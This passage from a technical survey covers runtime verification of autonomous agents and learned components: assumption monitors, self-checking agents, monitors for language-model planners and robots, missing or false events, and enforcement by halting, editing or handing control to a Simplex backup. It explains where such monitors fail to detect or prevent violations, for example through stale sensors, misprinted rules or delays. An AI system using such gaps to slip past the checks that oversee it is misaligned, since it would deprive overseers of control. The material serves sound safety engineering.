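| no assumptions, written by hand | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| no assumptions, from a trace expression | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| both assumptions, from a trace expression | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The assumptions reduce the time to about a quarter. A shorter version of the work from the same year, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, gives different figures but about the same proportional reduction.

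This first agent sometimes overrode the driver, which many people consider unacceptable in a car. Ferrando and colleagues therefore changed it so that it always obeys the accelerator pedal. The property can still be proved under the assumptions, but it is now false without them, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can prevent the car from ever braking.

Ferrando and colleagues then ran the new agent in a motorway simulator and caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. On acceleration, the monitor logged an error because the event "driver accelerates" was not acceptable in the current state. They describe the system as unverified from that point on.

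The proof shows that the agent satisfies the property if the driver behaves as assumed. Once the monitor reports that the driver has violated this assumption, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to this run, so it can't be used to predict either a crash or a safe outcome. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a violation need not be dangerous, since a car may cope well with a driver who presses both pedals.

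How much of the proof still holds depends on the property. For a safety property, the proof covers the part of the run before the departure, provided that the run could have continued within the assumptions. The cruise control property concerns what will keep happening, so the proof guarantees nothing useful after the report. If the driver lifted the pedal and the agent returned to a state that the model checker had examined, the guarantee could apply again from there, but the method doesn't check for this.

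The monitor alerts people when the assumptions have failed, which the proof alone cannot do. It does not make the assumptions more likely to hold, so it does not improve what Powell calls their coverage. The alert may come too late to prevent a crash, because it comes only when the driver is already accelerating. The monitor also receives the same beliefs as the agent, so a faulty sensor gives both of them false information.

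The method also depends on the proof and the monitor using the same assumptions. As printed, the formula for generating the simulated environment is too strict, because it requires exactly one of each pair of mutually exclusive beliefs to be present, rather than at most one. This would leave out a driver whose feet are off both pedals. The monitor accepts such a driver, so it would raise no alarm in a situation that the proof did not cover. This is probably only a misprint, but such mismatches are worth checking for.

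### Agents that check themselves

Stefania Costantini takes a different approach, in which agents monitor themselves. *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, by Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an early version that divides an agent into a base level that does the work and a higher level that supervises it. The higher level checks rules from time to time and can change the base level if a rule fails.

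Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, develops two kinds of built-in rule. With one kind, the agent checks its current situation and role just before an action, and proceeds only if the action is both permitted and ethical for that combination. For example, a police officer may arrest a suspect, but an ordinary citizen should call the police. A companion rule can block an action in specified circumstances. The designer has to define what counts as ethical, or have the agent learn it.

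The other kind of rule checks a condition at regular intervals and specifies a repair. One example requires an office to stay between 19 and 21 degrees from 8:00 to 17:00, with a check every ten minutes. If the temperature is outside that range, the agent adjusts it using the cheapest source of energy. The temperature can be wrong for almost ten minutes before the agent detects it. Costantini suggests checking more often or setting a stricter limit.

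Self-checking gives the rules access to the agent's own beliefs, goals and history. In one of Costantini's examples, a robot's battery should last six hours after charging. If the battery runs low after normal work, the robot alerts the user to a possible fault. If it runs low because the robot has been drying up a flood, the robot just recharges. An external monitor could distinguish these cases only if the robot published what it had been doing.

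Another rule is meant to drop any goal that the designer did not specify or the user did not approve. This could stop a learning agent before a bad goal leads to any action or message that an external monitor could observe. But the printed rule mistakenly uses "always" where it needs "never". Because the agent runs the repair when the condition is false, the rule as written keeps the unapproved goals and drops the approved ones. The same mistake would cause false alarms in an external monitor that only reports, but in a self-checking agent it would change what the agent does.

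A fault in the agent can also damage the checker. If the agent crashes, its checks stop. If it fails arbitrarily, the fault may affect the rules, the history they rely on or the clock that triggers them. Costantini's agents can also change their own programs, which include the rules, as they learn. The self-checking circuits in the early Delta-4 controller let some faults through, which is a reason for caution.

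An external monitor on another machine keeps running when the agent crashes, but it is less independent if it relies on beliefs the agent publishes, since a faulty agent may publish false ones. It therefore seems sensible to check actions from outside and have the agent check its own goals and beliefs. The agent could also send a message after each self-check so that an external monitor can detect if the checks stop.

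There is little evidence on how much self-checking slows an agent down. Costantini timed two versions of an agent that manages a queue and keeps duplicates out of it, one written in plain Prolog and one using the features of DALI, an agent language based on Prolog. The Prolog version was slightly faster for short queues and the DALI version for longer ones, up to 500 elements. Both versions perform the check, so the comparison doesn't show how much time an agent would save without it. Costantini advises designers to use as few rules as possible and to choose the intervals carefully.

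Vehicle makers also use self-monitoring. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites automated vehicle developer Zoox's "robot monitor", which is intended to keep an overall assessment of the health of the vehicle's hardware and software.

### Recent results with vehicles and learned components

*SENTIL* (2026) tested a monitor on a real autonomous vehicle during two hours of driving. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and checked 60 properties written in signal temporal logic and a probabilistic extension of it. Sensor data arrived 85 times a second, which left 11.76 milliseconds for each round of checks. The monitor met this deadline in all 612,000 rounds and reported 23 violations. The test shows that cheap hardware is fast enough to check this many properties, but not how many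 dangerous situations the monitor missed.

Monitors for agents that plan with language models can be faster still. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a monitor that took about 2 microseconds per event in one set of simulated missions. The researchers also compared their monitor with MonPoly on 18 simulated medical evacuations. MonPoly found five of the six violations that their monitor reported, and no others. While preparing the comparison, the researchers found an error in how they had placed events in the log.

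*GARV* (2026) uses a graph to add missing steps to a robot's high-level plan, then checks the expanded plan. In 28 test cases, adding steps increased the average plan length from 1.21 to 2.86 actions and the average check time from 0.54 to 0.69 milliseconds. The check times exclude running the language model and adding the steps, so they are a poor estimate of how long the robot would have to wait.

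All these monitors need events with a clear meaning, which is a problem when a robot relies on a neural network to interpret camera images. A designer may want a gripper that is holding an object not to drop it before reaching the deposit box:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathit{holding} \rightarrow (\mathit{holding} \;\mathsf{U}\; \mathit{atBox})\big)$$

Evaluating the formula requires determining from the images whether $\mathit{holding}$ is true. The gripper example comes from *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), which defines such basic statements directly on the network's learned representation of the scene. Temporal logic then combines these statements as usual, so the verdict can only be as reliable as they are.

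The monitor itself can also be a learned model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitors that check an explicit logical specification from those that recognise errors through heuristics or implicit specifications. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a learned monitor that follows the progress of a robot's task and triggers a prepared recovery when something goes wrong:

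| | Sorting tools (simulated) | Packing reels (real robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 | 13 |
| Trials completed | 39 | 35 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |

On the real robot, the monitor missed three of the 18 failures, and two recoveries did not work. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. The monitor did not require a formula defining a badly packed reel, but without such a definition it cannot be proved correct.

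Processing each stretch of observations takes 180 to 200 milliseconds, which seems fast enough for packing reels, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers almost three metres in that time.

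## Missing events and monitors that fail

The learned monitor on the packing robot may react late, but it receives its observations. Other monitors miss events because a message gets lost or no sensor detects what happened, so they have to reach a verdict from part of the run.

### What part of a run can prove

When a monitor observes everything, only the future is uncertain, and the three-valued verdict allows for every way in which the run could continue. When the monitor misses some events, the past is uncertain too. Bollig therefore defines the verdict over every run that fits the observations. If $S$ is the set of runs that the system can produce and $o$ is what the monitor has observed so far, the verdict on $\varphi$ is

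$$V(o,\varphi) = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if every run in } S \text{ that fits } o \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{violated} & \text{if no run in } S \text{ that fits } o \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{not yet known} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A run fits $o$ if its beginning would have produced exactly those observations. In Bollig's sense, an observer *knows* a fact if the fact is true of every run that fits $o$.

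Bollig gives four small systems in which one hidden error may occur. To make them concrete, suppose that a seal inside a pump may break once, and that an observer can hear the pump and see a warning light but cannot see the seal.

| System | What happens when the seal breaks | Can the observer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the pump runs for one more step, then stops, and the light stays on | yes, two steps later |
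| 2 | the pump runs on as before | no |
| 3 | the pump is silent for that one step, then runs on | yes, immediately |
| 4 | the pump runs on for any finite number of steps, then stops, and the light stays on | yes, but the delay has no limit |

A system is *diagnosable* if the observer eventually knows about every hidden fault. With $e$ for the fault, $\mathsf{K}$ for "the observer knows" and $\mathsf{P}$ for "at some point so far", the condition is

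$$\mathsf{G}\,(e \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{P}\,e)$$

A program can check this condition on a model before the run. System 2 fails it because a broken seal and an intact one sound the same forever. The designer has to add a sensor, since a better algorithm would not help. System 3 passes only because the observer counts the steps. If the log leaves out silent steps, system 3 looks exactly like system 2.

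In system 1, the observer can also rule out past faults. If the pump is still running at step 10, the seal did not break at step 8 or earlier. This conclusion is wrong if the real seal can break without stopping the pump.

Sometimes the designer wants to keep information from the observer. Bollig calls a system *opaque* if the observer never knows that a secret event has occurred. System 2 is opaque, which is bad for maintenance but would be useful if the observer were a burglar trying to find out when a tenant is asleep.

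### Losing one event

Often a monitor can detect that it has missed an event but not which one. Such a point in the trace is called a *gap*. The monitor can handle a gap by tracking every state it might now be in.

The monitor for the door that must stay shut until someone enters a code may miss an event while in Waiting. That event may have been a code, an opening or neither, so the monitor could now be in Cleared, Breached or Waiting. Cleared and Breached are permanent and have opposite verdicts, so no later event can show which verdict is right, and the monitor may as well stop. Missing an event after someone has entered the code does no harm, because the monitor is already in Cleared.

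A designer can look for such problems in advance. In 2017, Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister published an algorithm that determines whether a monitor can soundly check a given LTL formula despite a temporary loss of events, and builds the monitor accordingly. Tracking sets of states can also make a monitor exponentially larger. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) gives this as a reason to use smaller, approximate monitors for large properties. The properties in its tests had at most five states, so the growth may seldom matter in practice.

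### Estimating which message got lost

Some explanations of a gap are much more likely than others. Ancona and colleagues use this fact in their probabilistic trace expressions, which add probabilities to an ordinary trace expression without changing its syntax. For each set of event types that could come next, the designer states how likely each type is.

Their example is a fictional Mars rover that receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover acts autonomously, there are four possible messages:

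| Message | Probability | Rover's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ping | 0.90 | autonomous |
| stop | 0.03 | stopped |
| low speed | 0.02 | slow |
| maximum speed | 0.05 | fast |

In the other three states, Earth can send "keep", which leaves the state unchanged, or "revert", which makes the rover autonomous again. It can also send a command for either of the other two states.

The monitor stores each possible state as an expression $\tau$ with a weight $\pi$, together with the history that led there. In the first of two sets of rules, which Ancona and colleagues call the observation semantics, an event $e$ leaves the weight alone and a gap multiplies it by the probability of the message that may have filled the gap:

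$$\langle \tau, \pi \rangle \xrightarrow{\;e\;} \langle \tau', \pi \rangle \qquad\qquad \langle \tau, \pi \rangle \xrightarrow{\;\mathit{gap}\;} \langle \tau', \Pi(\theta)\cdot\pi \rangle$$

Here $\Pi(\theta)$ is the probability of event type $\theta$ among those possible in $\tau$. Suppose the autonomous rover misses one message and then receives "keep". Earth never sends "keep" to an autonomous rover, so that state drops out:

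| State | Weight after the gap | Weight after "keep" | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| autonomous | 0.90 | ruled out | ruled out |
| stopped | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| slow | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| fast | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The last column is not part of the method. Ancona and colleagues leave the weights as they are, so the weights here add up to 0.10. They explain why in another example, where a gap has two possible explanations with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the next event fits only the first. They argue that the 0.7 can't become 1 because the second explanation may be true, in which case the next event violated the protocol.

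This is a fair point, but the missing 0.9 isn't the probability of a violation on Mars. That probability would depend on how often Earth sends forbidden messages, which the observation semantics doesn't include. The observation semantics also ignores how likely "keep" is in each state. The second set of rules, the guess semantics, multiplies the weight by the probability of every event, observed or not. In the slow state, "keep" has a probability of 0.15, so the weight becomes 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003.

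Suppose that "keep" also has a probability of 0.15 in the fast state but 0.6 in the stopped state (both numbers are invented). The weights are then 0.018 for stopped, 0.003 for slow and 0.0075 for fast. After rescaling, the rover has about a 63% probability of being stopped, whereas the rescaled observation weights made "fast" the most likely state. If Earth also sent a forbidden "keep" once in every 1,000 messages to an autonomous rover, that explanation would have a weight of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the probability of a violation would be about 3% rather than 90%.

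Several gaps in a row take a lot of computation to handle. The rover has four possible messages in every state, so ten gaps have $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories. If only the current state matters, the monitor can add up the weights of histories that end in the same state and keep just four numbers. But a trace expression that grows with each event may have no such small set of states. Ancona and colleagues see decentralised monitors as one way to limit the number of possible histories. For example, if several rovers should have received the same broadcast, one that missed it can check what its neighbours received.

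Each gap must stand for exactly one event. The rover can meet this condition because it is due to receive a message every half hour, but a monitor that reads an irregular log may be unable to determine how many events it has missed.

Gaps can also represent disagreement between observers. Suppose three observers of the same run record $abcd$, $aecd$ and $abcf$. Ancona and colleagues combine these into $a\;\mathit{gap}\;c\;\mathit{gap}$, keeping only the events all three recorded. This is cautious, since it discards $b$ and $d$ even though two of the three observers recorded each. The group has a proof of concept in Prolog, and plans to analyse the method's complexity and try it in real settings.

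### What each method has to assume

The guess semantics has an older relative in the *hidden Markov model*. Such a model describes a system that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. The standard way to estimate the current state is the *forward algorithm*. If $A_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $B_j(o_t)$ is the probability that state $j$ produces the observation $o_t$, the weight of state $j$ at step $t$ is

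$$\alpha_t(j) = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\,A_{ij}\Big)\, B_j(o_t)$$

If the monitor observes nothing at step $t$, it leaves out the last factor. Ancona and colleagues show how to translate any hidden Markov model into a probabilistic trace expression, and prove that the guess semantics then gives the same weights as the forward algorithm. The reverse translation is not always possible, because trace expressions can count without limit.

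Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues brought this kind of state estimation into runtime verification in 2011. They deliberately switched the monitor off part of the time to save computing power, used a hidden Markov model of the program to fill in what the monitor had missed, and calculated the probability that the run satisfied the property. Kalajdzic and colleagues later added a quick look at part of the program's state at the end of some monitoring gaps, which lets the designer trade computing time for certainty.

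The method needs accurate probabilities, which is a serious weakness when components can fail in uncontrolled ways. Designers usually learn the probabilities from normal operation, but a failing component may no longer follow them, so the estimate can be least reliable during a failure, when it is needed.

In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) use no probabilities. They object to the convention in ordinary LTL monitoring that a statement missing from the trace counts as false. Their example is a rover whose camera inspects barrels of nuclear waste and sometimes can't distinguish a cut from a rust stain. The designer groups statements the monitor cannot tell apart, here "cut" and "stain". The group counts as true if all its members are true and as false if all are false. Otherwise it has no value.

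Besides the usual two automata for satisfaction and violation, the monitor needs a third for runs that leave the property undefined. This gives six verdicts. "Satisfied", "violated" and "undefined" are final. The other three are "not yet known" and two variants of it, one where the monitor can already rule out violation from the information it has, and one where it can rule out satisfaction. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever this monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would report the same.

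The drawback is that the monitor discards some of what the camera shows. If a barrel has a cut but no stain, the group has no value, so "there is a cut or a stain" is undefined. Under Bollig's definition, the monitor would evaluate it as true, because the group has no value only when exactly one of the two is present. The guarantee also holds only if the designer has listed all possible confusions and the remaining values are correct. If the camera is stuck on an old image of a clean barrel, the monitor will treat "no cut" as a fact.

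Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) instead use monitors with a model of the system to reason about hidden events and the future, much as Bollig's observer does with the pump.

| Method | What the monitor reports | What the designer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning from a model | what holds in every run that fits the observations | the model includes everything the real system can do |
| hidden Markov models | the probability that the run satisfies the property | the states and probabilities are accurate |
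| probabilistic trace expressions | the possible protocol states, with weights | the protocol and probabilities are accurate, and each gap is one event |
| imperfect information | one of six verdicts | the list of possible confusions is complete, and all other values are correct |

The imperfect-information monitor seems the safest of these for a component that may do anything, because it requires no assumptions about the component's behavior, but it will also reach the fewest verdicts.

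### Several monitors that combine their observations

Several monitors can also fill gaps by combining what they observe. El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018) describe how in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, which gives the theory behind their smart-home hierarchy. Each monitor stores its observations with time stamps and sends them to others, which merge them into their own memories. The result doesn't depend on the order of merging or change if a monitor receives the same observation twice.

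The monitor then substitutes the values in its memory into the property. If the property is $(a \lor b) \land c$ and the memory shows that $a$ is true and $b$ is false, the property reduces to $c$. Messages may arrive late or out of order, but El-Hokayem and Falcone assume that they all arrive eventually, that none contains false information and that all components share a count of rounds. These are common assumptions. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), most work on monitoring distributed systems assumes that no machine crashes and that no message gets lost, corrupted, duplicated or reordered.

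If monitors can crash and messages can take any length of time, a monitor cannot wait until it has received messages from all the others. Each monitor must eventually report a verdict based on what it has received, so different monitors may report different verdicts on the same run.

### How many different verdicts the monitors need

When crashes and unlimited delays are possible, the verdicts "true" and "false" may not be enough for each monitor. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014) point out that the natural rule of starting the recovery code as soon as any monitor reports "false" depends on those two verdicts being enough.

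Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, give an example of a property for which the four verdicts of RV-LTL are too few. It concerns two requests, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and their acknowledgements, $a_1$ and $a_2$. For each pair, either neither event occurs or both do, with the request no later than the acknowledgement. Suppose one monitor has observed only $a_1$. An acknowledgement without a request would permanently violate the property, but another monitor may have observed $r_1$. The first monitor therefore can't report "violated", and it has no reason to report "satisfied" or "presumably satisfied". "Presumably violated" already means that a request is waiting for its acknowledgement.

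Individual verdicts may differ as long as all of them together reveal the answer. A collection of verdicts that can result from a correct run must never also result from an incorrect one. The number of verdicts needed for this depends on how often new information can reverse the answer. In the example, consider a run of one step and add one fact at a time:

| Facts known | Does the property hold? |
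|---|---|
| none | yes |
| $r_1$ | no |
| $r_1, a_1$ | yes |
| $r_1, a_1, r_2$ | no |
| $r_1, a_1, r_2, a_2$ | yes |

The answer changes four times. The *alternation number* $k$ of a property is the largest number of such changes, over all finite traces, that can occur as a monitor learns more about the current state. Two sets of results use this number in different settings.

In the 2014 setting, the system's state does not change. Each monitor reads part of that state, exchanges information with the others and gives an opinion. Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that $k+1$ distinct opinions are always enough and that some properties need that many.

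The second setting has runs and LTL formulas, but the system waits for the monitors to finish with each state before moving to the next. For this setting, the 2016 conference version of the paper by Bonakdarpour and colleagues introduced a family of logics with $2k+4$ truth values. "Satisfied" and "violated" remain as final verdicts, and "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" each have $k+1$ degrees. With $k=0$ this is RV-LTL. The journal version shows that $2\lceil k/2\rceil+4$ values are enough, and that for every $k$ some formula needs at least $k+1$ truth values.

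With $k=4$, as in the table, the lower bound is five verdicts, and the upper bound falls from twelve to eight. The bounds now differ by three for any even $k$ and by four for any odd $k$, so the question is nearly settled in this setting. A program builds the monitors automatically by calculating $k$ from the formula and generating the finite-state machine that each monitor runs.

### Events whose order the monitors cannot establish

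Few real systems stop and wait for their monitors. In *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) let the system keep running and assume that delays have no limit and that all processes but one may crash. They prove that monitors in this setting can decide only properties that don't constrain the real-time order of events in different processes. Allowing monitors to give more kinds of verdicts doesn't remove this limit, because the result holds for any reasonable definition of "decide".

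A *register*, a shared variable that processes can read and write, illustrates the reason. Suppose it starts at 0 and consider two runs:

| | First | Second | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | process 1 writes 1 | process 2 reads 1 | yes |
| Run B | process 2 reads 1 | process 1 writes 1 | no, because nobody had written 1 yet |

Each process acts as a monitor and can exchange information with the other before and after its own operation. Suppose both do so before either operation begins and again after both have ended. Then a correct run and an incorrect one can give them the same information. In both runs, process 1 observes that it wrote 1, process 2 observes that it read 1, and their exchanges are identical, so they must give the same verdicts. The processes can't avoid this by taking turns, because a process that waits for a crashed one waits forever. More powerful ways of sharing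 memory don't help either.

This rules out *linearizability*, one of the most common correctness conditions for shared data. It requires that all operations fit into a single sequence that is valid for the object and preserves the order of operations that did not overlap in time. The door rule would have the same problem if one monitor observed the keypad and another the door, since the verdict depends entirely on which event came first. Bonakdarpour and colleagues avoid the problem only because their system pauses between states, which lets the monitors determine the order.

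Castañeda and Rodríguez recover some of these properties by attaching timestamps to the system's events, which show roughly when each operation took place, and by accepting a weaker guarantee, which they call *predictive*. Under this guarantee, the monitors always detect an incorrect run, but they may also raise an alarm on a correct one. They must then justify the alarm with an incorrect execution that the time-stamped system could also have produced. A false alarm therefore still reveals a fault in the system and may be as useful to a developer as a correct one.

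A still weaker version no longer requires all monitors to agree or to settle on an answer at once. The results for four objects are as follows:

| Object | Without timestamps | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| linearizable register | not decidable | decidable with the predictive guarantee |
| counter whose reads are eventually correct | only in a weak sense | only in the weaker predictive sense |
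| the same counter, if a read may also never exceed the number of increments begun so far | not decidable | only in the weaker predictive sense |
| ledger in which every entry eventually appears | not decidable | not decidable |

The second counter's extra condition depends on which increments had begun before a read ended, so it concerns real-time order. This condition alone makes the counter undecidable without timestamps.

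Monitors can do better if the clocks are known to be close. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023) assumes that any two clocks differ by less than a fixed amount $\epsilon$, which standard synchronisation software can ensure. Events far enough apart then have a known order, and the monitor considers every possibility for events close together. In one example, $\epsilon$ is two time units, and at time 1 one stream may have the value 3 or 5 and another 1 or 3. Their sum may therefore be 4, 6 or 8, so the monitor could rule out an alarm for sums above 10 but could not determine whether to raise one for sums above 5. The paper makes stricter assumptions elsewhere, namely that no monitor fails and no message gets lost.

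### Monitors that report falsely

All the results on crashing monitors assume that a monitor reports events correctly until it stops, so they do not cover arbitrary failures. Much less work covers a monitor that reports an event that did not occur or leaves one out.

Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, ask how many monitors must observe each event so that the correct monitors can reconstruct the complete run. If at most $t$ monitors fail, the answer is

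$$\text{crashes only: } t+1 \qquad\qquad \text{arbitrary failures: } 2t+1$$

If up to $t$ monitors can fail, and only by crashing, then $t+1$ observers always include one that survives to report the event. If monitors can fail arbitrarily, one monitor's report is not enough, because that monitor may have invented the event. When $2t+1$ monitors observe each event, at least $t+1$ of them are correct and will report it, while an invented event gets at most $t$ reports.

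Suppose four cameras watch the loading dock, one of them may be faulty, and at least three observe each event. Each camera's monitor sends its observations one time to all the other monitors. A monitor accepts an event that it did not observe itself when two cameras have reported it. It rejects an event when too few cameras have yet to report for the event to reach two reports.

If camera 4 falsely reports a dropped parcel, the other monitors at first have one report of it and may be waiting for another camera's report. They can't reject the event yet, because the missing report might confirm it. But since only camera 4 is faulty, the missing report will eventually arrive and won't include the parcel, so the monitors can then reject the event.

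Two observers per event would not be enough. Suppose only cameras 1 and 2 observe an event. Camera 1 is faulty and leaves it out, and camera 2 is correct but slow. The other monitors can't rule out that camera 2 is the faulty one and will never report, so they can't wait for it indefinitely and must eventually finish without the event. Digital signatures on the events wouldn't help, since no event in the example is forged.

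Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a person or program receiving the monitors' verdicts needs $t+1$ matching verdicts, because any smaller group could consist entirely of faulty monitors. For many properties, each correct monitor has to reconstruct the whole run before it can report "satisfied", since a single unobserved event could be the violation. It can report "violated" as soon as it observes a forbidden combination of events.

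The threshold is lower than the one for replicated components. Powell's formula requires seven copies of a component to survive two arbitrary failures, but here five observers of each event are enough. The monitors only have to recover the same set of events, not agree on who observed each one. They can recover it with one exchange of messages.

Rodríguez and colleagues apply their result to blockchain oracles, networks that supply outside information such as prices to programs on a blockchain. In Chainlink, a rotating leader collects signed prices from the nodes, chooses which to include, and combines them into a report. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a security analysis which found that a faulty leader could shift the reported price of Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a trace. Checking a report afterwards would require the complete set of prices, which the network does not reconstruct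 because that would slow it down.

The result covers only a single finished run. It also assumes that each event contains any timing information the property needs. This is why it can cover linearizability, which Castañeda and Rodríguez prove undecidable without timestamps.

Rodríguez and colleagues assume that the system's records reach the monitors unaltered. Three monitors that read the same broken thermometer count as three observers, though all three will report the same wrong temperature.

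## From raising an alarm to preventing the violation

Even a correct verdict changes nothing until someone or something acts on it. By the time a monitor reports that a door opened without a code, the door is open. *Enforcement* means using a monitor to block, delay or replace an action, not only to report it. The possible responses need increasing power over the system:

| Response | Example | What the monitor needs |
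|---|---|---|
| report | tell a guard that the door opened without a code | the events |
| run a recovery handler | send an intruder in the treasure room to jail | a way to act after the event |
| halt the program | stop a program that is about to send a secret file | notice of each action before it happens, and a way to stop the program |
| delay or suppress an action | reject a request to open a robot's gripper during a drive | a way to hold back single actions |
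| insert or replace an action | brake instead of accelerating | a way to act in the program's place |
| hand over to a backup program | let a simple program stop the car | control over all outputs, and a backup that works |

A monitor that can observe but not intervene can only report a violation or trigger a handler that limits the damage by other means, such as calling a guard.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

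In 2000, Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that check each step just before a program takes it, and either allow the step or halt the program. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems belong to this class. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so each run must satisfy or violate the policy on its own. This excludes "the output reveals nothing about the password", because that depends on what the program would have output with a different password.
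2. The monitor can't know the future. If the run so far violates the policy, the program might stop there, so the monitor must prevent this beginning even if a later event could have put things right. An enforceable policy therefore can't allow any continuation of a violating beginning.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violating run must have a finite beginning that already violates the policy.

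Together, the last two steps give every violating run a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts the program if it is about to send a message in the second state. The designer must identify every way in which the program can send a message, and some may be hidden deep in the system. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor.

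A monitor that can only halt a system cannot make it act. For example, it can prevent a shop from doing anything else between taking a payment and providing the service, but the shop can still take the money and do nothing.

There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce by halting the program. One example is "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer", because the clock keeps running after the program halts. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps, but this doesn't help the people waiting for the printer.

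### Events that the monitor cannot prevent

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make the difference precise by dividing events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

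The monitor can't prevent failures or ticks, but it can still enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because after a request and three ticks, the next tick breaks the rule and the monitor can't stop that tick.

Roughly, a monitor can enforce a policy if every violation occurs at a controllable event. Basin and colleagues show that a program can check this in advance and build the monitor for policies that a finite-state machine can describe. No program can do so for every policy described by a context-free grammar.

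Whether a monitor can enforce a property depends on the equipment as well as the formula. It can enforce "the door stays shut until someone enters a code" if it controls the lock, but not if people can push the door open. It cannot enforce the 30-degree limit in the medicine room by refusing actions, because the room can warm up by itself. The designer would have to start the cooling at a lower temperature and show that it works fast enough.

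### Holding actions back and releasing them later

A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce more than one that can only halt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call this kind of monitor an *edit automaton*. They judge enforcement by two requirements:

- It is *sound* if every run that leaves the monitor satisfies the property.
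- It is *transparent* if a run that already satisfies the property keeps its meaning.

A monitor that blocks everything is sound for any property that an empty run satisfies, but it is not transparent.

Suppose a rule requires a program to follow each group of deletions with an entry in an audit log. An edit automaton can enforce this as follows:

| The program attempts to | Actions carried out | Actions held back |
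|---|---|---|
| delete file A | none | delete A |
| delete file B | none | delete A, delete B |
| write the log entry | delete A, delete B, write the entry | none |

The monitor reports each deletion to the program as successful, but doesn't delete anything until the log entry arrives. If the entry never arrives, both files survive. A halting monitor would have to stop the program at the first deletion, since a deletion without an entry breaks the rule, so it would stop correct runs too. Database transactions hold changes back in the same way.

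Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every *renewal* property, provided that an empty run satisfies it and a program can check it on finite runs. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. The monitor can release what it has held back each time the run reaches one of these beginnings. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

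"Every file that the program opens is eventually closed" is not a renewal property. A program could close every file it opens but always open the next one before closing the last. Some file would then always be open, so the monitor could never release anything. "Every request eventually gets an answer" has the same problem in a busy system.

The theory also assumes that the monitor can hold back any action without the program noticing. This assumption fails if the program sends an email and needs a reply before it continues. The monitor can't obtain the reply without sending the email, and can't take the email back if the program then misuses the reply. Delaying an action may also change its effect if that effect depends on the time. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key.

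### Handing over to a backup program

A moving car can't wait while a monitor holds back its actions. For such systems, the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha pioneered, switches to another program while there is still time to prevent a violation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance program that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe program, and a monitor that selects which of them is in control. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. Now the untrusted program is often a neural network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit when the learned program may be in control, not to make it verifiable.

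The backup's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe. At each check, the monitor has to establish that the untrusted program can't take the system out of this region before the next check.

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, with a check every $T$ seconds. Until the next check, the untrusted program could accelerate at up to $a$. After that, the brakes take $\tau$ seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate $b$. The car needs a distance of

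$$d = \underbrace{vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2}_{\text{until the next check}} + \underbrace{(v+aT)\,\tau}_{\text{brakes respond}} + \underbrace{\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}}_{\text{braking}}$$

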